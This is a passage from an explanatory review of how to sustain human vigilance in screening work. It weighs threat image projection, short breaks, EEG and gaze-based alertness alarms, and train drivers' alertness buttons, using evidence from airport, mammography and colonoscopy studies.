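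A stronger test would switch TIP off for randomly chosen screeners and compare their covert test results with those of the other screeners. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 75% to 80%, it would need about 1,100 covert tests in each group. Each group would need nearly as many tests as Buser and colleagues had from four years at one airport, so several airports would probably have to take part.

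### Learning to spot the fakes

Screeners may learn to recognise the planted images rather than the weapons in them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners who rated a sample of TIP images reported visible flaws in 24% and an unrealistic situation in 26%. In a simulated task, security officers also detected threats more often when they lined up badly with other items in the bag.

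Familiarity could have the same effect. The libraries in Buser and colleagues' study showed each threat from four angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. The average screener saw about 345 fictional threats in six months, so screeners must have seen many of the same objects more than once. TIP hit rates rose over the four years, possibly because screeners became better at finding weapons or because they came to recognize the library's images.

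Planted targets could work less well if they look artificial, because they seem to draw attention to things that resemble them. If the fakes all have an odd edge, for example, screeners may learn to look for odd edges.

When a screener reports something suspicious, the system may reply that it has not inserted a threat. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who only ever sees fictional threats may then assume that the bag is safe. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, partly so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

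Some TIP systems insert an image of a whole bag instead of adding a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. Staff can check these images beforehand and remove the unrealistic ones. They can also include images of harmless bags to measure false alarms, which most TIP records lack. Whole-bag images work best when screeners don't have the real bags in front of them, as in a remote screening room.

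### Short breaks

Mackworth's half-hour break restored detection completely, but few employers could offer one every half-hour. Later researchers have asked whether a much shorter interruption would be enough.

In *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (2011), Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras had 84 people judge the length of lines for about 50 minutes. One group also memorised a few digits and had to respond when a digit appeared, which happened only twice. Performance fell in groups without such an interruption, but not in this one. Ariga and Lleras proposed that people gradually stop registering a goal that never changes, as they stop noticing a constant noise, and that briefly switching to another goal renews it.

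If vigilance declines because the goal fades from mind, a moment of different work should restore attention as well as rest does. William Helton and Paul Russell compared several kinds of interruption in *Rest is best* (2015) and found that people recovered most when they rested. That result fits the explanation that mental resources are depleted better than the fading-goal explanation, and it casts doubt on the two-digit interruption as a substitute for a break.

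*Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of breaks shorter than ten minutes in other kinds of work, found that they left people more energetic and less tired. Performance improved more after longer breaks, and it improved in clerical and creative work but not in cognitively demanding tasks. Screening is probably one of the demanding tasks, so a short break may make screeners feel better without helping them find more. What people do in the break may matter less, since *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* found that rest and exercise restored vigilance to a similar degree.

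Small benefits are also hard to measure. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* points out that tasks with rare targets yield few responses per minute, which makes them less reliable than tests in which people respond continuously.

Studies of professionals give little support for frequent breaks within a session of ordinary length. In Buser's thesis, ten-minute breaks did not improve detection in an hour-long test of 71 baggage screeners. English mammography readers became more willing to recall women after a break, but their cancer detection had fallen little, if at all, beforehand, so the break had little to restore.

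### Who should choose the break?

People who choose their own breaks can stop when they feel tired and carry on when they feel fresh, but this works only if they notice their performance getting worse. A reader can feel tired without knowing that their criterion has risen, and a screener with passengers waiting may keep going anyway. A fixed schedule protects people from that pressure but interrupts those who are working well.

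Another baggage-screening experiment, with 72 students, found no difference between fixed and self-chosen breaks, but its groups were small. Professionals in the large mammography studies and the airport trial of longer sessions could stop when they liked, but these studies had no otherwise similar group that had to stop at set times.

A better experiment would pair participants, with one choosing when to rest and the other resting at the same times for just as long. Since both would rest equally, any difference in detection would come from the first person resting when they needed to. Until someone runs it, a maximum session length with freedom to stop earlier seems sensible, because it keeps most of the advantages of both scheduled and self-chosen breaks.

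### Alarms that detect a lapse

An alertness alarm uses brain signals, eye movements or response times to estimate whether a person's attention has lapsed. It can then sound a warning, suggest a break or change the level of automation, for example by returning some work to a person who has had too little to do.

Brain signals are the most studied of these. In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity. Kamrud, Borghetti and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, tested whether a neural network could recognise a vigilance decrement in people it had not been trained on. The recordings came from three tasks, including the air traffic display from Hitchcock's experiments on cues. They identified declines from each person's accuracy and speed, trained the network on two of the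 tasks, and tested it on different people doing the third.

The network's balanced accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of declines it detected and the share of normal periods it classified correctly. The network did better than chance for 9 of 14 people.

An alarm with that accuracy would be a nuisance. Suppose a screener's performance has declined in 10 of 100 short periods, and the alarm is right in 64% of the declines and 64% of the normal periods. It would catch about six of the ten declines but also sound in about 32 of the 90 normal periods, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Screeners who learned to ignore many of the red frames on their X-rays would probably ignore this alarm too.

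*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) reports a best accuracy of 84% in a study of ten professional air traffic controllers, and only slightly less with two electrodes. By the same calculation, 84% would still give nearly two false alarms for every correct one. Kamrud and colleagues' figure is a better guide to how a system would perform on someone new, because they tested their system on unfamiliar people and an unfamiliar task.

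Response times are easier to record, but they may mislead in screening. In the reaction test that Sebastiani and colleagues used, a response slower than half a second usually counts as a lapse. But baggage screeners and mammography readers tend to speed up during a session. An alarm triggered by slow responses would miss this change, and one triggered by fast responses might go off whenever an expert had a run of easy images.

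Gaze tracking is promising because it can show which parts of an image a person has not looked at. But in two laboratory studies that *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites, live feedback about unsearched areas did not make people search more thoroughly or miss fewer rare targets. In the colonoscopy trial, however, doctors found more polyps with live gaze feedback. They may have had more to gain because the picture was moving and a polyp could pass the edge of the screen unnoticed. The system also responded to where the doctors looked and did not have to judge how alert they were.

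Neither EEG study tested whether an alarm led people to find more targets. Even an accurate alarm might come too late in a radar watch, because the missed signal could already be gone. It could be more useful in mammography, where software could put the cases read during a suspected lapse back on the reader's list. The extra work would be small if lapses and false alarms were rare.

### The train driver's button

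Railways have long used a much simpler alertness device. The driver has to hold down a handle or pedal, or press a button at intervals, to show that they are awake. According to earlier research cited in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026), drivers can learn to do this automatically, so they keep responding correctly even when paying little attention to the track.

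Bosch and colleagues tested 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six others on a real railway line. Each driver did a 15-minute drive, an hour-long memory task and another 15-minute drive. In the simulator, average sleepiness rose from 3.2 to 5.5 on a nine-point scale, but the average number of missed responses to the device barely changed (0.47 before and 0.43 after).

This is consistent with drivers responding out of habit, but it does not prove that they had become less attentive. They also reacted faster to orange objects beside the track on the second drive, perhaps because they had practised. The memory task was demanding, whereas a long stretch of automated driving is monotonous, so the two may affect attention differently.

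More sophisticated sensors did not clearly solve the problem. Heart rate and breathing changed as the researchers expected in tired drivers, but blinks and EEG did not, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On the real train, vibration also disrupted some sensors.

The device fails because a driver can respond without looking at the track. A screening system that asked people to click a box every few minutes would have the same weakness. A realistic planted target avoids this because the screener has to search the image to find it. If the fakes are easy to recognise, though, TIP comes closer to having the same problem.

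### Which measures have the best evidence in real screening?

Prompts about how a person is searching have the strongest support. In the randomized trials in Wuhan, doctors found more adenomas when a monitor warned them that they were withdrawing the camera too fast, and live gaze feedback also improved detection in patients. This evidence comes only from colonoscopy, and it is much better at showing a higher average than a smaller decline over a session. (The safety-net alert in German breast screening also led to many cancer diagnoses, but it works only when the AI has found something suspicious.)

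Bursts of planted targets have changed the decisions of both cytologists and airport screeners in tests. Threat image projection (TIP) is already in daily use, but no controlled comparison has shown that it helps screeners find real objects. The likely rise in false alarms matters more in breast screening than at an airport.

Breaks rank below planted targets for improving detection within an ordinary session, although researchers have studied breaks far more in real work. The hour-long test of professional baggage screeners found no benefit, and the mammography records make a large one unlikely. These results don't justify abolishing breaks, because breaks reduce tiredness and may matter more in longer sessions or when the workload is high.

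Alertness alarms have the weakest support. They can detect some declines in alertness in the laboratory, but nobody seems to have shown that one helps working screeners find more targets. A button that screeners press only to show they are awake should rank last, since people can learn to press it without looking at their work.
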